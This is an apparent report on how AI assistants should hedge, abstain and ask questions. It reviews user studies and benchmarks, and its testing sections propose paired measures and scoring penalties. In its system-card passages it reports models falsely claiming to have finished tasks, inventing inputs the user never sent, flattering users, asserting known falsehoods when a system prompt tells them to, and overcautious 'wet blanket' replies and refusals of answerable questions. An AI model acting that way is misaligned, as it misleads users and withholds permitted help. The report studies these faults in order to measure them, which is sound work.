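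In the third version, the researchers used the correct solutions to put hedges only on wrong moves. People accepted 34% of wrong moves with the hedge, compared with 59% with the description alone. They accepted 74% of right moves, compared with 79%, which was not a significant difference. People in this version did about as well as those who could see the board.

A real assistant doesn't have the correct solutions, so the fourth version showed a hedge whenever the model's uncertainty, which the researchers had separately prompted it to report, passed a threshold. Of these hedges, 69% fell on wrong moves. Acceptance of wrong moves with a hedge fell from 57% to 41%, a change that could be due to chance. Acceptance of right moves with a hedge fell from 87% to 49%. For wrong moves without a hedge, acceptance rose from 56% to 62%, so some people may have taken the absence of a hedge as a sign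 that the move was right.

The 69% precision is only slightly better than hedging at random would have achieved, because about 64% of all the moves were wrong. The model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.5 on these moves, which is no better than chance. The experiment therefore compares perfectly placed hedges with almost random ones. It can't show how users would respond to an estimator with an AUROC of 0.8 or 0.9, which some models reach on factual questions.

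In the medical study, the first-person group was nine percentage points more accurate than the group that saw no hedges. Poelitz and colleagues describe the study as finding that hedges reduced reliance without improving accuracy, which matches the comparison within the first-person group, where people were about equally accurate on hedged and unhedged answers (75.7% and 73.6%). Random hedges may have helped in the medical study but not in the puzzle because people with a medical question could look the answer up. People judging a recorded puzzle move had nothing else to consult, so a hedge could help only if it was in the right place.

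Likewise, in the crash case, even a poorly placed "probably" may lead users to find the cause if they can open the log. Otherwise, it may only discourage them from trying the right fix.

### Confidence labels and source links

A developer can show doubt beside a reply instead of in its wording. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should I Trust This?* with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer came with no indicator, one of three displays of high or low confidence, source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

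Participants rated the answer and the chatbot on scales from 1 to 5. After learning whether the answer was right, they rated trust and overall impression again. Of these measures, overall impression is the closest to satisfaction. Nobody had to act on the answer, so the experiment did not measure reliance or decisions.

Before people learned whether the answer was right, the indicators had small effects. Perceived accuracy averaged 3.77 for answers marked as high confidence and 3.62 for those marked as low confidence. Confidence labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages, by about 0.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary). After people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator had no significant effect on trust or overall impression, while trust differed by about 1.9 standard deviations between right and wrong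 answers.

Indicators may still be useful, since a confidence label is meant to help users before they know whether an answer is right. A better reason to doubt them is that ratings given before users knew the truth differed little between right and wrong answers. Perceived accuracy averaged 3.78 for right answers and 3.63 for wrong ones, even though the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

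People may also misunderstand the labels. The researchers interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 about designs like these. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. A label such as "About 85% of answers like this turn out right" would rule out most of these readings, if the developer has the data to support it.

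#### Whether people open the sources

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. About 95% said they checked AI answers some of the time. Reviewing the sources was among the most common methods, and asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common. In the medical experiment, though, participants clicked at least one link for only about a third of the answers. One wrote that if a link's title agreed with the answer, they assumed the answer was right. This is risky because cited pages are often on topic without supporting the claim. Several interviewees preferred to see the relevant passage beside the answer, which would at least save them from searching for it.

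#### Hiding the doubtful parts

Developers can also remove doubtful content or make it vague, and an experiment with 148 people tested these approaches. Warren and colleagues cite evidence that removing incorrect information can raise trust. They also cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers.

Higher trust is good only if the claims left after filtering deserve it. A filter such as conformal factuality can also remove true claims without the user knowing.

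#### Whether users learn from experience

Users may need feedback to learn how reliable an assistant is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports two experiments with assistants that were helpful, unhelpful or a mixture of the two. When participants learned after each conversation whether the advice had been right, they came to rely on the three assistants to different degrees. In the second experiment, the researchers recruited 144 psychology students and gave them no feedback, and reliance did not change systematically with experience. People who had been more confident in their own first answer were less likely to follow the assistant when it disagreed.

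A user whose application keeps crashing soon learns whether a fix has worked, but someone who asks about a historical date or a drug interaction may never find out that the answer was wrong. Accurate hedges matter most for questions of the second kind, because the user won't learn from experience how far to trust the assistant.

### How people rate refusals

A refusal leaves the user with no answer to accept or reject, so studies of refusals mostly measure satisfaction. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 US adults 18 general-knowledge questions, each with a reply from an AI system. One group saw nine true answers and nine false ones. The others saw two or four refusals, and the rest of their replies were half true and half false. Half of those who saw refusals got only "I'm unable to answer that question". The other half were also told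 that the system had found either too little relevant information or conflicting information.

After each reply, participants rated their satisfaction with it from 1 to 5. They were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals. They were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals even though they rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones on a separate five-point scale.

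| Refusals among 18 replies | Satisfaction with a bare refusal | Satisfaction with an explained refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason helped when refusals were rare. With four refusals, the improvement was too small to be statistically reliable.

Average satisfaction over all 18 replies was 3.38 in the group with no refusals and 3.21 in the group with two explained refusals. Two ratings of 1.91 and sixteen of 3.38 would average 3.22, so the ratings of the refusals themselves account for almost the whole difference. The refusals did not noticeably lower satisfaction with the other replies.

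At the end, participants rated the system as a whole. This score, also from 1 to 5, was the average of 13 items on qualities such as friendliness, competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and on whether people intended to use the system. It did not differ significantly between the five groups. With about 120 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 points, but it found no sign that a few refusals badly damage people's opinion of an assistant. Refusals didn't improve that opinion either. People rated the answers from a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those from one that never did.

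The experiment may make refusals look worse than they need to be. Participants had no use for the answers, so false ones did them no harm. The refusals also offered no next step, whereas the model rule requires the assistant to name what is missing and how to get it. A refusal that ended with "The error log would show which component failed" might score higher, but Nahar and colleagues did not test refusals of this kind.

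### Questions that make people less careful

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that annoyance at being interrupted by a clarifying question may not be the greatest risk. Its 180 participants each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or renting a flat. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two multiple-choice questions about their preferences and followed the answers in its plan. The other half got a plan straight away.

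Each participant received three plans that were supposed to meet three stated requirements, but two of the plans each broke one requirement. For example, someone who wanted to fit a smart lock within a week and said they would install it themselves might get a plan for self-installation with a two-week delivery time.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
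| Time spent reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |

All four differences were statistically significant. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly, so a team that tracked only trust and satisfaction would have seen what looked like a harmless improvement. The questions raised acceptance of correct plans by 15 percentage points and of faulty plans by 13, so people relied on the assistant more but did not get much better at telling good plans from bad.

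Some of this extra acceptance was deserved, because the plans fitted people's preferences better after the questions. The share of plans that drew requests for preference-based changes fell from 19% to 11%. But people also felt less need to double-check. They accepted 60% of faulty plans when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the task feel settled. People may instead have looked less closely at a part that visibly followed their own choice, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

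An assistant can compensate by rechecking the user's requirements in the parts it asked about. It could also remind the user what is still unconfirmed: "I've planned for you to install the lock yourself. I haven't confirmed that it will arrive this week."

Participants found the questions easy to answer, rating the effort 2.8 out of 7. They only had to choose between two options each time, so the rating doesn't show how they would feel about having to find a log file. The study also didn't cover evidence requests, which might affect reliance differently. When an assistant asks for a log, the user learns that it hasn't seen something important. After supplying the log, however, the user might assume that the assistant has read it correctly.

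Users are unlikely to do the checks that an assistant skips. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed a plan that broke a stated requirement, and only one noticed a statement that contradicted its source. In the main study, people opened at least one source for 46% of plans without questions and 37% of plans with questions, a difference that may be due to chance.

### Differences between users

Nahar and colleagues measured how much people dislike uncertainty, as part of their need for cognitive closure, with items such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". People who scored high rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher on the 13-item scale than the systems that did. For people with average or low scores, there was no significant difference.

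The same people were worse at recognising false answers. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points among people with a low need for closure. An assistant that dropped its caution for users who dislike it would therefore leave the people least likely to notice an error without a warning. It could instead give them a shorter reply with a definite next step, such as "I can't tell from this. Rename the folder and restart the app."

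Preferences also depend on the subject. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 79% of respondents thought it important to know when a chatbot lacks confidence for health questions, 59% for everyday information and 42% for role-play and games. This broadly matches the rule that warnings are needed more when an error could do more harm.

One person may also want different treatment at different times. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants with four simulated users, each with 14 preferences, such as how much an assistant should explain and when it may act alone. About a third of these preferences differed between work and private life. The researchers based the users on television characters, so this figure illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is among real people. Most of the memory systems tested helped the assistants little. One system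 helped them choose the right behaviour, but they then applied preferences in the wrong setting. For example, they treated permission to act alone at work as permission to message the user's family.

Developers can let users choose how much explanation they get and how often the assistant asks about minor details. Users should not be able to turn off warnings about serious harm, such as data loss, because someone who asks for fewer interruptions has probably not considered that they would miss these warnings.

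### The case for usefulness and the case against satisfaction

Developers who want fewer hedges can argue that an assistant helps nobody if people abandon it for a more confident one. Caution also has a drawback whenever the assistant is right, because the user either checks a correct answer unnecessarily or does without it. If the assistant is usually right and its confidence estimates are poor, most of its warnings will fall on good answers. Abstaining has a similar drawback, as the simulation by Yona and colleagues showed.

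The puzzle experiment gives this argument its strongest support, because misplaced hedges nearly halved acceptance of the correct moves they marked. The medical experiment also supports it, since first-person hedges made people less inclined to use the system. The low ratings for refusals show that people dislike getting no answer. But all three experiments tested blunt forms of caution, either hedges placed at random or nearly so, or refusals with no next step. They show how much harm bad caution does, which is a reason to improve the confidence estimate before adding hedges.

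The opposing argument is that satisfaction is the wrong target because people usually rate a reply before they know whether it is right. They may reward confidence, length or the feeling of being understood, and an assistant trained on those ratings learns to guess. The refusal study supports this most directly, because people preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. In the study of clarifying questions, both satisfaction and acceptance of faulty plans rose. In the medical experiment, hedges made people less keen to use the system but led them to more correct answers.

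Satisfaction is still somewhat informative. People preferred true answers to false ones, and they were more satisfied after clarifying questions partly because their plans suited them better. Designers can reasonably use satisfaction to choose between two wordings that lead to equally good decisions. Impersonal and first-person hedges may be such a pair. Impersonal hedges did not reduce people's desire to use the medical system, and the people who saw them did not differ significantly in accuracy from those who saw first-person hedges. A larger study would be needed to show whether impersonal hedges protect users as well as first-person ones do.

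Designers should put the accuracy of the user's decision ahead of satisfaction when an error could harm someone's health or lose them money or data. They can reasonably prioritize satisfaction and speed when an error would waste only a few seconds, such as a wrong guess about which Rochester the user meant.

These experiments measured what people did in a single session, usually for payment, so participants had little reason to leave. People who said they wanted to use a system less might or might not stop using it in practice. OpenAI's decision in March 2026 to reduce unnecessary caveats after user feedback suggests that customers complain about over-hedging, but we can't tell from complaints whether the caveats had prevented mistakes. To measure how much honesty hurts a product, a developer would have to give different versions to comparable groups of customers for several months, and record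 both how many came back and how their decisions turned out.

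## Testing whether the assistant does it

Before release, a team can test whether an assistant is honest, but learning whether customers stay with an honest assistant takes months. Each behaviour needs two measures: how often the assistant does it when it should, and how often it does it when it shouldn't. With only the first measure, an assistant that always hedges, declines or asks would get a perfect score.

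### Paired measures

| Behaviour | Should be high | Should be low |
|---|---|---|
| Marking claims | Share of inferences and assumptions it marks as such | Share of supported claims it marks that way |
| Hedging | Share of wrong answers it hedges | Share of right answers it hedges |
| Abstaining | Share of unanswerable questions it declines | Share of answerable questions it declines |
| Asking | Share of cases where it asks for something that would change its advice | Share of cases where it asks although nothing is missing, or it could look up the answer |

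An assistant that hedges every answer scores 100% in both columns, and one that never hedges scores 0% in both. The difference is zero in both cases, so the presence or absence of a hedge carries no information. The team should still report both figures, because leaving out a needed hedge and adding a needless one do different amounts of harm.

The difficulty of the test questions also matters, because hard questions make an assistant's hedges look more useful than they are to people who ask easy ones. Suppose an assistant hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If it gets 80 of 100 questions right, it hedges 12 wrong answers and 8 right ones, so 60% of its hedges fall on errors. If it gets 95 right, it hedges 3 wrong answers and 9.5 right ones on average, so only 24% of its hedges fall on errors.

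An assistant could do well on all four pairs by saying very little, because it can't mislabel a claim it doesn't make. The team should also record how often the user ends up with a correct answer they can use.

Varying the evidence in one case is a cheap way to produce test questions for both columns. For the crashing application, the versions might be:

| What the assistant receives | What it should do | Failure this catches |
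|---|---|---|
| A full log that names the failed component | Give the diagnosis and name the log | A needless hedge or question |
| No log | Ask for it, and suggest only steps the user can undo | A guess stated as fact |
| A log that stops before the error | Report what it shows and ask for the rest | "The log shows..." without support |
| No log, and a user who can't get one | Give a marked guess and a step the user can undo | A second request for the log |

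Graders should count abstentions separately from safety refusals, which are unrelated to the model's knowledge. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* shows how much this can matter. Claude Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions when an older model answered the ones Fable 5 refused, but 56% if those refusals count as failures.

### Two assistants and 100 questions

Suppose two assistants answer the same 100 questions. Assistant A gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Assistant B gets 65 right, gets 10 wrong and declines to answer 25. Each right answer earns one point, and declining earns nothing.

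| Points lost for each wrong answer | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 65 |
| 0.25 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 1 | 40 | 55 |
| 3 | −20 | 35 |

A has five more right answers than B but also 20 more wrong ones, so A scores higher on accuracy alone. If each right answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts one, B scores 15 points higher. The two tie when a wrong answer subtracts 0.25 points (5/20), and B leads at any larger penalty.

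The penalty should reflect how much a wrong answer sets back the product's users. The results don't measure this, so they can't determine which row to use. Suppose a correct diagnosis saves the user 20 minutes. If a wrong one makes them spend two minutes clearing a cache for nothing, the penalty is 0.1 and A is better. If it makes them spend 20 minutes rebuilding their settings, the penalty is 1 and B is better. Declining to answer can also set the user back. If B loses a fifth of a point for each question it declines, its score drops by another five points and the break-even penalty for a wrong answer rises to 0.5.

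The team should set the penalty before it sees any scores, so that it can't choose one that favours the assistant it already prefers. If some errors are much worse than others, each question should have its own penalty.

Two commercial models differed in the same way in spring 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of only 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest net score, 33, and its accuracy in the company's March results was 55%. GPT-5.5 must therefore have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and Gemini about 22%. GPT-5.5 would score higher than Gemini only if each wrong answer subtracted less than about 0.13 points.

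### What existing tests cover and miss

#### Factual recall

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of that test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model can't search and is told in the prompt to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth in the first results, because only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

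The best net score rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 44 in September 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67, even though the new version dropped questions that had become too easy. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost the same, so there is little sign that models have memorised the public ones.

The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. In the example above, A's rate is 30/30, or 100%, because it never declines, and B's is 10/35, or 29%. Used alone, this measure doesn't penalize a model for declining too often. In September, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably knows few of the answers and declines nearly everything.

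The rate is still useful alongside accuracy. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, so its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the questions it fails to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4%, so it answers at most about 4% of all the questions wrongly. A company might prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, despite its lower net score, if an error could seriously harm its users.

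None of AA-Omniscience's four grades is for hedged answers, and a reply that says more context is needed counts as "not attempted". The benchmark therefore tests whether a model declines to answer when an answer exists but the model doesn't know it, not whether the model marks its inferences, states its uncertainty or asks for evidence.

#### Unanswerable questions

A team can use AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues built from 20 datasets, to test whether a model declines the questions it should. The team can limit the test to the types of questions its users are likely to ask. If the assistant can search, the team should leave out questions whose answers may have changed since the model was trained.

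The benchmark gives equal credit for every form of abstention. To check whether the assistant asked for the right information, the team needs a list of what is missing from each question, as in VagueBench.

#### Following a written rule

OpenAI's Model Spec Evals come closest to testing a rule like the one in this report. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe published 596 short conversations that test 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Each conversation has a note for the grader defining compliance in that case. GPT-4o complied in 72% of conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

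The overall score is weak evidence of how well a model states uncertainty, because there are fewer than three conversations per clause. The conversations are everyday ones without images, long exchanges or attempts to trick the model, and all count equally toward the total. They also predate OpenAI's October revision of the Spec. Guo and Wolfe advise comparing models within a section of the Spec and not taking the absolute scores too seriously. A team can use the same format to test its own rule, pairing one clause with one conversation and a short note for the grader.

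#### News and public information

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests chatbots from the user's side. For its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, researchers put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. People then graded the replies to 22 of the questions on five criteria. One of these, transparency, covers stating uncertainty, citing good sources, acknowledging limitations and separating fact from opinion.

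Many of the answers to Full Fact's 22 questions were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But some gave outdated figures as current, and several presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The assistant could have asked where the user lived or stated which nation it was assuming. Full Fact's criteria give credit for stating this assumption but don't separately measure whether the assistant asks. Twenty-two questions are also too few to compare chatbots closely.

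In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded four assistants' answers about the news. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that, of more than 3,000 replies, 31% had a significant problem with sourcing, 20% with accuracy and 14% with missing context, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed many of the faulty replies.

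Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that 9% of ChatGPT's replies contained at least one factual error, compared with 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. However, Claude models have led AA-Omniscience for much of 2026, so a good result on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Longer replies are also more likely to contain an error because they make more claims, so a team should count errors per claim as well as faulty replies.

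#### Work by agents

Tests of agents often don't let them ask the user questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AA-Briefcase, in which agents carry out simulated business projects. Agents are told that they can't interact with the user and should record any clarifying assumptions in their final summary. Graders don't see the outside sources that the work cites, so for those citations they check only that each one is present, specific and well formed.

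Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, is stricter. Graders compare each document with the source files, and a single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. That penalty suits a contract but would be too harsh for a list of restaurants.

#### System cards

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, long documents that accompany new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes three sets of factual questions. The main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Anthropic counts invented facts about the world separately from "input hallucinations", in which the model makes up material it was supposed to have received, for example by discussing an error log that the user never sent.

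Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions without search, the model abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. The two models' net scores are equal within the margin of error, so the net score alone doesn't show this difference. Mythos 5 would be the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer were clearly above 1, and Mythos 5.1 if it were clearly below 1.

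Honesty on factual questions also doesn't guarantee honesty elsewhere. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. But when it judged the harm to be low, it was more likely than recent Claude models to follow a system prompt telling it to assert something it knew to be false. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported much less hallucination and flattery, but qualified this with a measure of "wet blanket" responses, which overcorrect for these faults.

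Short questions can't test judgements that take an expert days to assess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of trials in which biologists and other specialists worked with Claude Mythos 5.2. The model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and overestimated the originality of minor variations on existing work. A team whose assistant gives this kind of advice needs experts to grade some complete pieces of its work.

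### How far to trust the results

#### Chance and repeated runs

An assistant may give different answers to the same question, so one run can mislead. Jackson and colleagues repeated their test ten times on a sample of models and found a standard deviation below 0.005, presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, which would be less than half a point on the published scale. Averaging over thousands of questions removes most of the variation, but a team with 50 questions should run each one several times.

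An average over runs can also hide unreliable answers. Some benchmarks therefore use pass^5, which counts a question only if all five attempts succeed. An assistant that is right 90% of the time on every question, independently on each attempt, would average 90% but score about 59% on pass^5. The Open Data Institute found extremely high variance and a "long tail" of poor answers when it tested models on questions about British public services. The team should read its assistant's worst replies as well as calculate the average.

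Repeated runs don't show how much a score depends on which questions the team happened to choose. In the example with 100 questions, B's lead at a penalty of 1 was 15 points. If A and B had been given different questions, the standard error of that lead would be about 11 points, so the lead could easily be luck. If both are given the same questions, and B's answers differ from A's only on the 25 it declines, the standard error falls to about 5 points. Teams should therefore always test two versions of an assistant on the same questions.

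Testing for rare but serious failures requires more cases. If an assistant is tested on 100 independent cases and never recommends a destructive step without evidence, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% at the same confidence level takes about 300 cases without a failure.

#### Rewordings and long conversations

The team should ask each question in several ways, since wording alone can change whether a model declines, as in Moon's experiments. They should then measure how often the assistant's behaviour changes between versions that mean the same thing. Five versions of 100 questions should not be counted as 500 separate questions, because the versions share a subject.

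If developers adjust the prompt until the assistant passes the test, the score will overstate how well the assistant does on new questions. They should keep a second set of questions to use only before a release.

Most of the tests above use single questions or short exchanges, so the team has to write its own long conversations. In one, the assistant makes a guess early on, and 20 messages later the user asks for a summary. The assistant should still call it a guess in the summary. In another, the user disputes a correct diagnosis. Here too, the team needs to measure both how often the assistant changes its answer when the user offers new evidence and how often it does so when the user merely insists.

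#### Errors by the grader

Most large tests use a model as the grader, and the grader makes mistakes. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grader models for its main index. The better grading raised scores slightly but hardly changed the ranking of the tested models.

Grading mistakes matter more as assistants improve. Suppose an assistant gets 10% of its answers wrong, and the grader misses one in ten of those errors and marks 5% of the right answers as wrong. The measured error rate is then 9% + 4.5% = 13.5%, and a third of the reported errors are actually right answers. If the assistant improves to 5% wrong answers, the measured rate is still 9.25%, and about half of the reported errors are right answers.

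A grader may also favour models like itself. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking to grade the Model Spec Evals, and GPT-5 Thinking got the highest score, slightly above a newer model. The difference may be real or due to chance, but using a grader from another company would help to check for bias. OpenAI takes the median of five grades for each reply, which reduces random variation but can't correct a consistent bias. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis spreads the grading across models from three companies to reduce this bias.

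People should grade a sample of replies and compare their grades with those of the model used as a grader. Jackson and colleagues compared four possible graders this way and chose the one that agreed most with people. Guo and Wolfe wrote sample replies, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked that the grader gave the same labels. Forum AI found that graders it had calibrated against experts matched the experts' judgements far better than ordinary models did. The sample should include hedged answers, partial answers and requests for evidence, because a grader that handles plain answers well may still confuse these.

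#### Wrong reference answers

The answer key can be wrong too. Suppose three of 100 reference answers are wrong and each answer marked wrong loses one point. An assistant that answers every question correctly is marked wrong on three and scores 94, while one that declines those three and answers the rest correctly scores 97. Errors in the key therefore reward abstention. They also matter most for strong models. If a test marks 12% of a model's answers wrong and 3% of the key is faulty, the key could account for a quarter of the apparent errors.

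Some questions have more than one right answer. Jackson and colleagues' question-writing software first produced "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Many cases fit that description, so the software then added the court and the year. Some answers also go out of date, so each answer needs a date and a source.

To find errors in the answer key, testers can recheck the questions on which several strong models agree with each other but not with the key. They should also recheck some of the models' answers that the key marks as right. Otherwise they will correct only the errors that lowered the models' scores and leave those that raised them.

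### From symptom to remedy

When a test reveals a problem, someone should first read a few failed replies to check that the grader and the answer key are right. The table then gives the most likely cause and the easiest remedy to try first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong answers that change when the team asks again | The model has a signal of doubt that it doesn't express | Ask for a confidence figure, and give the model tested phrases for it |
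| The same confident wrong answer every time | The model has learned a falsehood | Supply a document or a search tool |
| Hedges on right and wrong answers alike | A general instruction to be careful, or a poor confidence estimate | Remove the instruction, then compare estimators on the team's own questions |
| About 90% confidence in everything | The model uses only a narrow range of figures | Compare several answers to the same question |
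| Many refusals of answerable questions | A blanket permission to abstain, or too large a penalty in training | Ask for a confidence figure and let software apply the threshold, or lower the penalty |
| Definite answers to questions that lack a detail | Training on answerable problems only | Add a "missing information" field that the model fills in before it replies |
| Questions about complete requests | A prompt that encourages questions in general | Allow a question only if the answer would change the advice |
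| Relevant citations that don't support the claim | The model writes the answer and the citation together | Check whether the answer follows from the cited text alone |
| "The log shows..." when there is no log | The label is a writing habit | Have software attach the source |
| Different behaviour after a harmless edit to the prompt | The decision depends on wording | Move the decision into software |
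| Careful replies early in a conversation and guesses later | The instruction loses its effect | Repeat the key lines before the latest message |
| Good test scores but bad decisions by users | Users miss or misread the marks | Watch users work with the replies, and change the wording |
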